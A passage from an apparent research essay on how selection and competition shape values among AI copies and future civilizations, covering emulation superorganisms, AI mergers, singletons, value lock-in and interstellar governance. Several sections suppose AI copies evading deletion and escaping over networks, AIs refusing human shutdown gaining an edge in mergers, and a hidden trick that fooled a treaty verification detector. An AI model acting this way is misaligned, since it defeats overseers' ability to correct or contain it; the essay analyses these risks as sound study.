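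Deletion also makes the copies easier to trust. Examiners could question a copy at length, put it in staged situations and inspect its software. The results of such tests go out of date for a human employee, but every working copy in a superorganism is only a few hours or days away from the state the examiners approved, so one thorough examination covers a billion workers. Copies that expect to be deleted soon also have little reason to take bribes.

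Suppose one copy in a million turns against the group each day. A group of a billion copies then gains 1,000 traitors a day. If the group replaces every copy each night, it never has more than about 1,000 traitors. Without replacement, it would have roughly 365,000 after a year, even if none of them recruited anyone.

### How such groups could come to dominate

In a Malthusian economy like Hanson's, even a modest advantage in productivity can be decisive. If a superorganism's copies do three times as much work per hour of computing as independent emulations, and the price of work just covers the copies' hardware, an independent emulation earns only a third of what it needs to keep running.

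Superorganisms would also be formidable in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but only by losing 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. Citizens who value their own lives would find that prospect terrible. A superorganism could rebuild its numbers on captured hardware, so its members would see the losses as much like an ordinary day's deletions. The acceptance of deletion that makes the copies work together reliably would also make them very dangerous to other powers.

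A country could ban superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a rival that allowed them could soon be far ahead. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to prevail unless some worldwide authority controls selection. They might create that authority themselves. Two rival superorganisms could police a treaty with joint teams of copies from both sides, working inside software that everyone could read. The teams would send only short public messages and would regularly return to a saved state, so neither side would need to fear that inspectors would leak its secrets. Enough such treaties could bind many groups into a singleton.

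In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted this argument, pointing out that species and human organizations achieve strong loyalty on small scales, such as a single body or a team, but much less on large ones. A mind's values may not be stored in a small, separate part of it. When parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may diverge too, and detecting this could take substantial resources. A group that relies on one template also gives up specialization, because there may be no easy way to merge what a thousand differently trained copies have learned. Hanson thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of the same gains, since a copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for it.

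These objections are stronger against a single worldwide superorganism than against superorganisms in general. Hanson expects every worker in a given trade to be a copy of the same highly trained emulation, and he grants that those workers would find it somewhat easier to cooperate.

### One goal in a large organization

AI systems that are not emulations might avoid the problem with specialization. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, observes that companies stop growing when the cost of coordinating their staff outweighs the benefits of size. Much of that cost arises because the staff want different things, so managers have to monitor people who would rather not work, and colleagues hide information that might hurt them. Copies of one AI with the same goals could ask one another for information and trust the answers.

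Suppose a monopoly makes engines at a cost of 20 each and sells them to a monopoly that makes cars. At a price of *P*, customers buy 100 − *P* cars, and for simplicity the engine is the carmaker's only cost. The engine maker profits most by charging 60 per engine, and the carmaker then adds its own margin and charges 80 per car. They sell 20 cars and make a combined profit of 1,200. If they merged and passed engines along at cost, they would charge 60 per car, sell 40 cars and make 1,600. Human companies may lose the extra 400 to bureaucracy after a merger, but copies with one goal might keep most of it. Dai sees no efficiency reason why one AI shouldn't run a whole economy, and suggests that countries that arrange this could outcompete those that refuse.

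The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that a huge, complicated plan is hard to communicate even when everyone shares the same goals. He also asked what would eliminate less efficient countries without war. Dai answered that such countries would survive but have less and less say over what happens to the universe. He admitted that relying on theory here is risky, since many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets.

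Dai thinks AI groups could grow larger than Shulman's because AI copies could probably specialize while keeping the same goals. In the earlier experiments, though, agents in teams built on the same Claude model still left dangers for their teammates to fix, so common training doesn't guarantee good teamwork.

### Merging two goals into one

Agents that start with different goals might also adopt a common one. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) proposed that two AIs could build a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, and then give it everything they own. The wiki entry *values handshakes* quotes Scott Alexander's example of an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. If both agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they can build a successor that wants a 60–40 mix instead of fighting.

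Suppose there are 100 planets. Half are rich in iron, and each of these can produce 2 units of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks. The other half are rich in copper, and each can produce 1 unit of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks. The paperclip AI owns 60 percent of each kind and the thumbtack AI owns 40 percent. A war would destroy a fifth of the planets and leave the winner with the rest.

| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
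|---|---|---|
| War (average result) | 72 | 48 |
| Peace, with each AI using its own planets | 90 | 60 |
| Merger with weights of 60 and 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Merger with weights of 70 and 30 | 150 | 0 |

With weights of 60 on paperclips and 40 on thumbtacks, a copper planet is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to the merged AI if it makes paperclips and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if it makes thumbtacks. The merged AI therefore uses copper planets for thumbtacks and iron planets for paperclips, and both founders get more than they would in peace. But once the weight on paperclips exceeds two thirds, the merged AI makes only paperclips. If every planet suited both products equally, it would make only paperclips even at 60 and 40, and the thumbtack AI should refuse to merge. To avoid this, the founders could draw lots for all the planets with 60–40 odds, or write a joint goal in which each extra paperclip counts for less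 than the last.

Both sides gain only if the merger beats their best alternative. Here the two AIs could also have reached 100 and 100 by swapping planets. Merging is better than trading if bargaining, guarding borders and enforcing contracts would use a lot of resources.

Each founder must be able to verify that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thinks this is easier than finding out what an existing AI is running, because both founders can watch the construction. The founders must also agree on their relative strength, and each must know that the other has handed over everything, without keeping a hidden factory or a spare copy of itself. A founder might also misstate its goal to get better terms. Minds that can't merge could instead rewrite themselves to share a goal and have a trusted third party check the result. Dai notes that the last two groups would have no third party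 left.

A merger may not preserve the original mixture of values either. The economist John Harsanyi recommended maximizing a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that this is generally not the best deal available to founders who know their beliefs differ. Each founder would accept a machine that gives more weight to whoever predicts its observations better, because each expects to be the better predictor. After every observation, the machine multiplies each founder's weight by the probability that founder had assigned to it.

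Suppose the paperclip AI expects a signal to appear half the time, while the thumbtack AI expects it to appear 80 percent of the time. If the signal appears five times in a row, the weight on paperclips falls from 60 percent to about 13 percent, and after ten times it is about 1 percent. The weights change by repeated multiplication, just as population shares do under selection, and one founder's values can nearly vanish even though nobody has outcompeted the merged AI. A civilization that merged to protect its values could still lose them this way, although this isn't value erosion in the usual sense, because both founders agreed to the gamble in advance.

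Merging might also put cautious AIs at a disadvantage. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it could probably not merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a large advantage, competition would then favor AIs that don't accept human control. It could also work against any mind that wants to stay free to change its views about what is valuable.

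### How bodies restrain selfish cells

Animal bodies are a much older example of groups of copies. Most of the cells in a body never pass their genes to the next generation. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) explains that selection can favour this sacrifice because the sperm and egg cells carry the same genes. Many animals also start each generation from a single cell. If that cell has a selfish mutation, every cell in the new body will share it, and the body will do badly against bodies of cooperative cells. Some animals set aside their reproductive cells early in life, so a selfish mutation in the skin or liver can't reach the offspring. In a superorganism, resetting copies to the saved template would be like starting again from a single cell, with the template serving as the reproductive cells.

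*Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) tested this reasoning on a fungus. In eight lines, neighbouring colonies could fuse into one, while eight other lines came from a mutant that couldn't fuse. After 31 rounds of growth, the mutant lines made as many spores as at the start. All eight fusing lines had evolved cheats, which put less into the shared tissue and took more than their share of the spores, and the average yield of these lines had fallen to a third. Both sets of lines had passed through single-celled spores in every round, so resets may do little good if copies from different templates then share hardware and rewards.

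A body never fully restrains its cells. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, list five things that cooperative cells do: they limit their own division, die when they should, stick to their specialized jobs, share resources and maintain their surroundings. Cancer cells break these rules. An AI copy that evaded deletion, multiplied without permission and hoarded computing power would be acting much like a cancer cell.

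Selection among cells goes on even in healthy people. Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, examined cells from inside the mouths of 1,042 volunteers and found 46 genes in which mutations helped cells spread. In older people, 10 to 20 percent of the mouth cells carried such a mutation. Most of the mutant patches were microscopic, so the body seems to cope by limiting how far these mutant cells spread, without eliminating them all.

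Elephants weigh over a thousand times as much as rock hyraxes, their small relatives, yet both have a cancer rate of about 4.5 percent. Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, discusses a new analysis in which larger species get more cancer, but less than their size would suggest. Protecting the template for new copies may matter more than resetting the copies often. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* reports that organisms that set aside their reproductive cells early have more cell types, but those that always restart from one cell have no more cells or cell types than those that reproduce by splitting.

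Superorganisms have one serious disadvantage compared with bodies, which is that a renegade copy could escape over a computer network. A cancer normally dies with its host, so it has no time to evolve elaborate ways of cheating. Howe and colleagues mention exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, whose cancers spread between animals and have adapted to evade their hosts' defences. An escaped copy that found enough hardware to double its numbers every day would have a billion descendants in 30 days, and they could keep adapting long after the original group had gone.

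### Selection between groups

Resets could stop a group's values from changing as long as the template stayed the same. Assadi adds that if AI systems' goals did drift, people might undo the damage by restoring an earlier state. But someone would have to notice the drift and still want to reverse it.

A group of copies under competition has to keep updating its template because its rivals are improving theirs. Each time it makes its most productive copy the new template, it also spreads whatever values that copy has, so selection can act on the group's values again. Loyalty tests might catch a copy that cares less about the group, but they could easily miss one that cares slightly less about music or strangers.

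Selection between groups would continue even if every template were perfectly stable. Suppose one kind of group doubles every month, while another kind gives its copies some leisure and grows at a rate one tenth lower. By the share formula, the second kind would fall from 99 percent of the population to 1 percent in about 11 years, even if no copy's values changed. Cooperation within a group also doesn't make the group gentle toward others, just as the almost perfect cooperation among a tiger's cells doesn't make the tiger gentle.

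This competition most directly rewards willingness to be deleted. That willingness can come from love of humanity, a theory of personal identity or devotion to a dictator, and each motive is equally useful to a group that wants to reclaim the hardware. The values that the copies preserve would therefore depend on which minds became templates. Shulman suggests choosing and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence, so that the groups that grow from them, and any singleton they form, stay closer to human values. But he warns that evolutionary pressure might produce a population with "quite inhuman values" before a singleton forms.

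## One authority that controls selection

Bostrom concluded from his scenarios of unconscious or joyless workers that only a singleton could save eudaemonic agents if competition would by default eliminate them. He didn't claim to know that competition has this effect. The share formula shows that the need for a singleton depends heavily on the size of the handicap, since a value that slows its holders' growth by a trillionth doesn't need protection.

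He also rejected the idea that the winners would deserve to win. A plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than the mammals, but few people would call that a good outcome.

### Keeping dangerous types from arising

An authority could try to prevent agents with harmful values from appearing. This looks feasible for harmful values caused by copying errors. An emulation can check a copy against the original several times before running it, and engineers can encrypt a replicator's controls so that almost any random change destroys the machine instead of altering it.

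But minds can also change without copying errors. Emulations that exchange modules may combine them with unpredicted results. An enhancement may interact with the rest of a mind, and a mind may come to care only about growth as it matures or encounters a new idea. Bostrom says a society might have to ban enhancement, personal experimentation and any reorganization of itself to prevent all these changes. He considers such a fossilized world undesirable in itself.

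A ban would also come too late. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves as often as they could and give up all leisure to do it. If one person in ten billion were like this, and that person's lineage grew 1 percent a month faster than everyone else's, it would make up half the population after 193 years. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove these people beforehand. He therefore gives prevention a supporting role, for instance through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

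### Changing what succeeds

The other remedy is to change the conditions of success so that eudaemonic agents do well. Laws and customs already help determine who prospers in any society, so this need not mean propping up the unfit.

The crudest policy would ban the outsourcing of mental work, but that would sacrifice the large savings some outsourcing brings. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. Suppose a mind saves 50 units by renting a weather-forecasting module and 3 by renting one that writes its letters. With a tax of 5 units on each outsourced job, it would still rent the forecasting module but would stop renting the letter-writing one.

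A simple model gives an idea of the tax rate. Suppose that minds which outsource everything increase their wealth by 10 percent a year. Eudaemonic minds manage 8 percent, because they spend the difference on friendship and art, and they hold a fraction *e* of all wealth. The authority takes *t* percent of the outsourcers' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic minds, which adds *t*(1 − *e*)/*e* percent to theirs. The shares stay constant if both groups grow equally fast:

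10 − *t* = 8 + *t*(1 − *e*)/*e*, which gives *t* = 2*e*

| Share of wealth the eudaemonic minds keep | Yearly tax on the outsourcers' wealth | Growth of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.2 percent | 9.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 1 percent | 9 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.8 percent | 8.2 percent |

Reserving a modest share of resources for eudaemonic life therefore requires little sacrifice. Bostrom doesn't want to eliminate the other agents, since many would be harmless and useful. The authority needs to act only against those that would reduce the total resources left for eudaemonic life.

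He also suggests restricting what non-eudaemonic entities may own. An authority could allow an unconscious company to run a mine, for example, but require that eudaemonic agents hold all its shares. The company's growth would then make its owners richer, and it could not accumulate resources for itself.

All these policies require officials to tell which minds are eudaemonic. In the middle row of the table, the subsidy adds 1 percent a year. A mind that only pretended to have friends and enjoy music would collect the subsidy and still earn 10 percent, so it would grow at 11 percent while honest minds grew at 9. If one subsidized mind in a million were a fake at the start, the fakes would match the honest minds after about 760 years. Consciousness is the hardest trait to test for, because an unconscious mind could describe a rich inner life. If the test were badly designed, the subsidy would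 also select against the minds it was meant to protect.

### Why a free market would not do the same job

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a market would be enough to sustain eudaemonic life. The opposing argument is that people who value such a life can pay for it themselves, and that governments don't usually tax investment to make sure people spend enough on enjoyment.

One is the danger that property rights will fail. Each side could steal from the other, but he expects the less productive side to lose more than it gains.

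The eudaemonic agents' own values may also change, or their offspring may have different ones. Suppose 99 percent of minds are eudaemonic, and each year one in a thousand of them stops being so. To keep the share at 99 percent, about a tenth of the other minds would have to become eudaemonic every year, even without selection.

The survival of eudaemonic life is a public good: everyone who cares about it benefits, whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a million people each value it at 100 units, and a fund of 10 million units would guarantee it. If they all gave 10 units, each would be 90 better off. But one person's 10 units raise the chance of success by only a millionth, worth a ten-thousandth of a unit to them, so nobody gives. A contract that bound each signatory only if enough others signed might raise the money without a world authority. Someone would still have to make sure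 the fund was spent on its purpose long after the signatories had died or changed their minds.

### Why a local power would lose

A single country could adopt these taxes within its own borders. Bostrom argues that selection would then simply operate between countries.

Suppose one power uses the tax to keep half its wealth owned by eudaemonic minds and so grows 9 percent a year, while a rival containing only outsourcing minds grows 10 percent. If they start with equal wealth, the first power will have 29 percent of their combined wealth after a century and about 1 percent after 500 years. If emulations achieved the same growth every month, the 500-year decline would take 42 years.

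A government that foresaw this decline might cut its eudaemonic programmes long before any rival threatened it. As with individual agents, the loss is worse if the richer power can also take what the poorer one already has.

Some eudaemonic agents might join a permanent alliance during a war over resources. That alliance would in effect be a singleton, so Bostrom thinks it better to create one directly and avoid the war. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, an alliance or a moral code that everyone shares and enforces. He thinks surveillance, lie detection or a series of disasters that discredited a divided world could help one to form. He concedes that a singleton would raise the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression.

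### A constitution kept by copies

A singleton that lost its values after a few centuries would only have postponed the problem. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed descriptions of almost any values perfectly, and to run institutions that competently pursued those values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions.

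They consider values locked in once it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt values from outside a much reduced set. A locked-in society could still change considerably within that set.

The philosopher William MacAskill summarized their method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The rulers train an AGI to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it, then give it power over the machines that serve as police and soldiers. Those machines obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal machines and bring doubtful cases to the AGI. The rulers store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As its successors learn and change, the rulers can reload the original to check whether the successors still have the same goals.

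Comparing copies is a very effective way to protect a record. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of being wrong when the time comes to compare them, the failures are independent, and the keepers restore every copy to the majority version. With three copies, the majority is wrong if two or three have failed:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 percent

With five copies, at least three must fail, and the chance drops to 0.001 percent. That is still too high for an institution that makes a million such comparisons, but adding a few more copies lowers it enough.

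| Copies | Chance that one comparison goes wrong | Chance of at least one failure in a million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 percent | practically certain |
| 5 | 0.001 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 29 percent |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1.2 percent |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | less than 1 in a million |

If the keepers made one comparison a year, fifteen rather unreliable copies would almost certainly preserve the text for a million years.

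### Keeping the meaning as well as the text

The constitution might promise every conscious person an equal share of energy. Ten thousand years later, there might be minds that split into a thousand parts each morning and merge again at night. Even if every stored copy of the constitution still had the same words, those words would not determine whether such a mind gets one share or a thousand.

A mind can apply its values to cases that its makers never considered, which no list of rules can do. This is the reason to keep the original AGI as well as a written text. Forethought's essay compares reloading the AGI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

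But voting is much less effective at preventing errors in judgement than errors in storage. Identical minds that receive the same question and evidence will tend to give the same answer. If that answer has a 1 percent chance of violating the original values, the chance is still 1 percent however many copies vote.

The same applies to any flaw in the copies' shared design. Suppose that between one comparison and the next there is one chance in 10,000 that someone discovers an argument or a piece of code that subverts this design. Adding more copies does not reduce that risk, and someone is more likely than not to make such a discovery within 7,000 comparisons. An authority could use several interpreters, built differently by different teams, so that no one flaw affected them all. Such interpreters would sometimes disagree even when none was faulty, so the authority would need a rule for settling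 their disagreements, and that rule might itself need interpreting.

Another difficulty is that the original mind knows nothing of the science and customs that developed after its makers stored it, so somebody must brief it before it can judge a new case. A briefing can change its views, and whoever writes it has great influence over the verdict. Starting a fresh copy for each case, as a superorganism does, would keep the changes from accumulating. The authority could also have rival parties write separate briefings.

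It also matters which version of the authority checks each upgrade. Suppose each upgrade changes the interpreter's ruling in one case in a thousand. If each version approves only the next, the changes build up, and after 1,000 upgrades as many as 63 percent of rulings may have changed. If the original examines every version and rejects any that differs from it in more than one case in a thousand, the total change stays within that limit. This works only for cases that the original can understand, and there may be fewer of those over time.

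Bostrom proposed a similar arrangement for individuals, called a safety pact. Before altering itself, a mind gives trusted agents, perhaps including a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change within a set time if its earlier self would have objected. A strict overseer would block moral learning as well as corruption, because both make a mind approve of things it used to reject.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson objected that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a lot. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots".

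His examples are a good reason not to assume that whatever lasts will stay the same. They are weaker evidence against the method in *AGI and lock-in*, since hardly any city has had founders who could return every year to inspect it. The comparison with software is harder to answer, because old programs usually fail when the systems around them change, even if their own code is intact. A constitution could fail in the same way.

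### Factions inside the authority

Bostrom requires a singleton to regulate its own affairs so well that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise, including one caused by selection among its officials. Suppose that every year the singleton expands the law enforcement agencies that report the most violations. Agencies that are quick to find violations, or that invent them, will come to dominate the government even if no official sought power.

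One remedy is to fill the government with copies of a single mind. Forethought's essay gives the example of a Stalin who could make every member of the Politburo, the police and the army a copy of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. Identical minds have less to quarrel about, but copies that do different jobs may still diverge, as Hanson warned about superorganisms. The copies would also all have the same weaknesses.

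MacAskill expects a dictator with AGI would have little need for secret police, because designers could create citizens who sincerely supported the regime. This would greatly reduce the risk of popular revolt, but it would also make the office that designs new citizens the most valuable office to capture. A faction that held it for one generation could give the next generation different values without breaking any other law.

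### Governing across interstellar distances

The authority would find it much harder to supervise colonies around other stars. If a colony 1,000 light years away asks for instructions, the reply arrives at least 2,000 years later. To a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, that wait would seem like two million years.

Bostrom proposes building obedience into the colonizing probes. Each probe would have a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require it to give the same desire to its offspring. Standards of verification would rise with technology, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could also perfect these methods before settling space, since a delay of a few thousand years would put only a tiny fraction of the reachable galaxies out of range.

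With so many colonies, one may eventually defect even if the risk for each keeps falling. Suppose 100 million settled systems each have a one-in-a-billion chance of defecting per century. If that risk stays constant, the chance that at least one system defects is about 10 percent in the first century and 63 percent over a thousand years. If the risk instead halves every century, the chance that any system ever defects is only about 18 percent. But if it falls more slowly towards zero, to half its initial level in the second century, a third in the third and so on, the chance that some system has defected passes 50 percent after roughly 57,000 years and keeps rising towards certainty.

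*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* applies this kind of reasoning to weapons that could destroy a galaxy. These include self-replicating killer probes and, if physics allows it, vacuum decay, a collapse of space into a more stable state that spreads at the speed of light. With enough independent systems and enough time, somebody would eventually use one of these weapons. The post considers a network of aligned superintelligences that would watch all activity across the galaxy. Each would act separately because messages between them would take so long.

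If the loyal systems around a defector can contain it, the singleton loses only one star. But if there is a weapon against which no defence works, the singleton needs perfect obedience, which none of the methods for preserving values can guarantee. A network of this kind would also be closer to Bostrom's shared moral code, with a local enforcer at every star, than to an ordinary government. Each enforcer would need protection against the same changes as everyone else.

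### Meeting a rival from outside

A singleton escapes selection only as long as it has no competitors. Hanson expects any civilization that dominates Earth to meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, so he doesn't consider permanent lock-in a real prospect. His estimate is speculative, and MacAskill gives only about even odds that aliens would ever settle our part of the universe if life on Earth died out. Even if Hanson is right, values could stay locked in for the millions of years that Finnveden and colleagues consider feasible, but not for trillions.

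Bostrom's argument about local powers would then apply to the singleton itself. If it had spent part of its wealth on eudaemonic life while the aliens spent everything on growth, it might meet a richer and better armed opponent. It could race first and turn to eudaemonic life later, like Shulman's Eudaimonians. Their race ends, but a singleton that fears an unknown rival never learns that the danger has passed, so it could postpone eudaemonic life for as long as it lasted. To avoid this, it would have to accept some risk of defeat, or find that a small part of its resources was enough to defend itself.

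### How long early choices could last

*AGI and lock-in* is about what technology would permit. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill went further and argued that events this century are fairly likely to have effects that last about as long as civilization does. He estimates that these events will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much possible futures differ in how good they are. He thinks most of that reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

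He points out that history has been unstable partly because rulers died and could not choose their successors' values. Digital minds need not die, and they could fix their own preferences or those of their descendants. New inventions have also upset old regimes, but eventually there may be few left to make.

Rulers could stay in power for a million years without having the means to do so at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure itself for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and keeps doubling. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each stage has a 95 percent chance of success. If every stage lasted ten years, the government would have a 60 percent chance of surviving a century. If the stages double in length, it has the same chance of surviving 10,230 years, and a 25 percent chance of surviving 1.3 billion. These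 longer survival times assume that the government can keep doubling the length of each stage without lowering its chance of success.

*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3 (2022)* disputes the claim in MacAskill's book that society is malleable now and will later harden like cooling glass, calling it contentious. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* grants that some early choices could have lasting effects, but finds no evidence that we can predict whether those effects would be good. For example, immortal rulers might entrench their mistakes, or they might have time to learn from them. This unpredictability is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to create a permanent authority, but it matters less for the stability requirement, which concerns whether values that are already good would survive.

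On the forum LessWrong, a reader of MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, also objected that redesigning minds would act like faster evolution, and that actors who locked themselves in would lose to those who could still change. This is a good argument as long as such rivals exist, so a singleton would have to be in control before they outgrew it. It would also have to keep its aims fixed while staying free to change its methods.

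On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the same summary offered a simpler reason to expect stability, one that requires no enforcer. The reader argued that values change largely because technology, the economy and the population do, and that all of these will change more slowly after a period of rapid growth and settlement. Assadi drew almost the opposite conclusion, that slower technological change gives selection time to take full effect. Slow change would preserve values that carry no competitive handicap, but the others would still need protection.

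Hanson worries mainly about the protector. He accepts that competition may eventually make values converge, but guesses that central bodies with the power to regulate it would make them converge much faster. He says that MacAskill ignored this danger when he recommended regulation in his book. MacAskill did acknowledge in the book a "lock-in paradox", in which a society must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, he argued against fixing today's best guesses forever, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet.

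A constitution could allow for this by protecting a procedure for changing its values instead of the values themselves. But anyone who wanted to make the values worse could also use that procedure. For example, if two thirds of the citizens can amend the constitution, someone who designs that many citizens could design them to vote for the amendments they want.

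## Many powers with no one above them

A multipolar civilization, with several independent powers and no authority above them, avoids a singleton's risk of worldwide tyranny, but it has no one to tax the fastest growers or stop a power maximizer. Its members can keep values that put them at a competitive disadvantage only if they restrain one another or if each can safely ignore the rest. It is unclear whether they could do either. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, which announces a May 2026 workshop, includes the open question of whether any equilibrium would preserve human values that are not competitive.

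### The odds of an unchosen future

Assadi describes three conditions that could each keep competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that give an advantage. Separate powers could coordinate well enough to ban them together. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its rivals without losing its influence over the future.

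If an unchosen future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each condition has a 50 percent chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, this lower bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent.

| Chance that each condition fails, given that the earlier ones failed | Lower bound on an unchosen future |
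|---|---|
| 90 percent | 73 percent |
| 70 percent | 34 percent |
| 50 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.8 percent |

Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, not to defend a particular estimate. Someone equally sure of every condition would have to be more than 78 percent sure of each to bring the bound below 1 percent. The true probability could also be well above the bound, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. But the calculation assumes that humanity survives long enough for competition to take effect. A 20 percent chance of extinction before then would lower the 12.5 percent to 10 percent.

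The bound depends heavily on whether the conditions tend to fail together. If each fails half the time, but always at the same time as the others, perhaps because some new technology makes both conquest and deception easy, the bound is 50 percent. One condition may also make up for the lack of another. Assadi points out that the more technology favours defence, the further ahead a country must be to conquer the rest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and its artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the South's influence. Strong defences make world conquest less likely and a world government less necessary.

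The premise that an unchosen future is certain if none of the three conditions holds seems too strong, because under the share formula a value with a handicap of a trillionth would survive almost any competition. If unrestrained competition overrides people's choices only 60 percent of the time, the bound falls from 12.5 to 7.5 percent. An unchosen future also need not be bad, so none of these figures is an estimate of value erosion.

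### Bargains between rivals

Groups often solve shared problems without a government. Assadi takes an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom: in the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that fishing at one didn't interfere with the others. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so everyone had a turn at the good spots. The fishers monitored one another and enforced the rules themselves. Countries did something similar when they agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

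Alanya had a small, fixed group of people who could see one another's boats, but rival powers can hide what they have. This can prevent a bargain even when war would hurt both sides. Suppose two powers dispute 100 star systems, and a war would destroy 10 of them. If both know that the stronger power has a 60 percent chance of winning, war is worth 54 systems on average to the stronger and 36 to the weaker. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the stronger power between 54 and 64 systems.

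Now suppose each has secret weapons. The stronger power puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, and the weaker puts its own at 50 percent. They therefore expect a war to leave them with 63 and 45 systems, or 108 in total. No division of the 100 systems can give both that much, so they fight.

They could settle the disagreement by revealing their weapons, but that would help each side prepare against the other's. The United States, for example, would struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without making them easier to destroy. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might help, because these cryptographic methods prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A leader's determination is even harder to demonstrate, but reliable lie detectors or minds that others can inspect could make this possible. Assadi warns that technology may improve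 deception just as much.

Bargaining is also easier when the parties have a lot to lose. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income and is zero both at subsistence and after destruction. The table shows the largest risk of destruction that a mind should accept for a chance to double its income.

| Income now (subsistence = 1) | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 23 percent |
| 1,000 | 9 percent |
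| 1 million | 5 percent |

A power maximizer, for which twice the resources are twice as good, should accept up to a 50 percent risk of losing everything for a chance to double its resources, however rich it is. Rich powers that are easily satisfied would have more reason to keep the peace. Assadi warns that this depends on present human psychology, which could change. A Malthusian economy would also remove the wealth that makes such powers cautious. In this example, a mind at subsistence has nothing to lose, so it should take any gamble it has some chance of winning.

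Powers that wanted the same things would have less to bargain over. Assadi mentions several ways they might come to agree. Apparent conflicts of values may turn out to be disagreements about facts, which better research could settle. If there are moral truths, everyone might discover them, and even if there are none, careful reflection might lead different minds to similar conclusions. However, a power maximizer could discover a moral truth and still not want to act on it.

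### Promises that survive a change in power

Two powers that agree about their strength may still fight because neither can trust the other's promises. Suppose the weaker power in the example accepts 40 systems. The stronger power uses the other 60 to grow until it would win a later war 80 percent of the time. It can now expect 72 systems from fighting, so it demands at least that many, which leaves the weaker power at most 28. If the weaker power foresees this, it will prefer to fight at once, which would get it 36 systems on average.

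A deposit might make the promise believable. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for environmental treaties, in which countries hand over a large sum when they sign and lose it if they cheat. The stronger power in the example could gain up to 22 systems by breaking its word, so it would have to deposit something it values more than those systems. A multipolar civilization has no obvious place to keep the deposit, since whoever holds it must be safe from both sides. Cryptographic escrow services need no central institution, but today they mainly serve criminals, such as in ransomware payments. These services could also only hold assets that a computer program can control, which might not include stars.

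Rivals could instead build "treaty bots" together, robots designed to enforce an agreement whatever their makers later want. This works only if neither side can sabotage the design, which is hard to rule out. The Underhanded C Contest, for example, invites people to write programs that look innocent to expert readers but contain a hidden trick. In 2015 the task concerned two countries that had agreed to dismantle nuclear weapons. A detector would compare each object with a trusted sample and report only "yes" or "no", to avoid revealing secrets. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. A country could then claim credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Assadi notes that a language designed for formal proofs about programs might have blocked this trick, but that the two sides could still misunderstand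 what they had proved.

AI systems might not need a separate enforcer if they could show each other their code, or rewrite themselves so that they could not break a promise. Some writers therefore expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly. Assadi is unconvinced because such systems, if they resemble enlarged versions of present ones, may understand their own workings little better than we understand our brains. He allows that they might redesign themselves to be easier to read, and they would have a reason to do so if readable minds got better deals. But a power could build another, uninspected mind the day after an inspection, so the inspectors would have to watch its factories as well.
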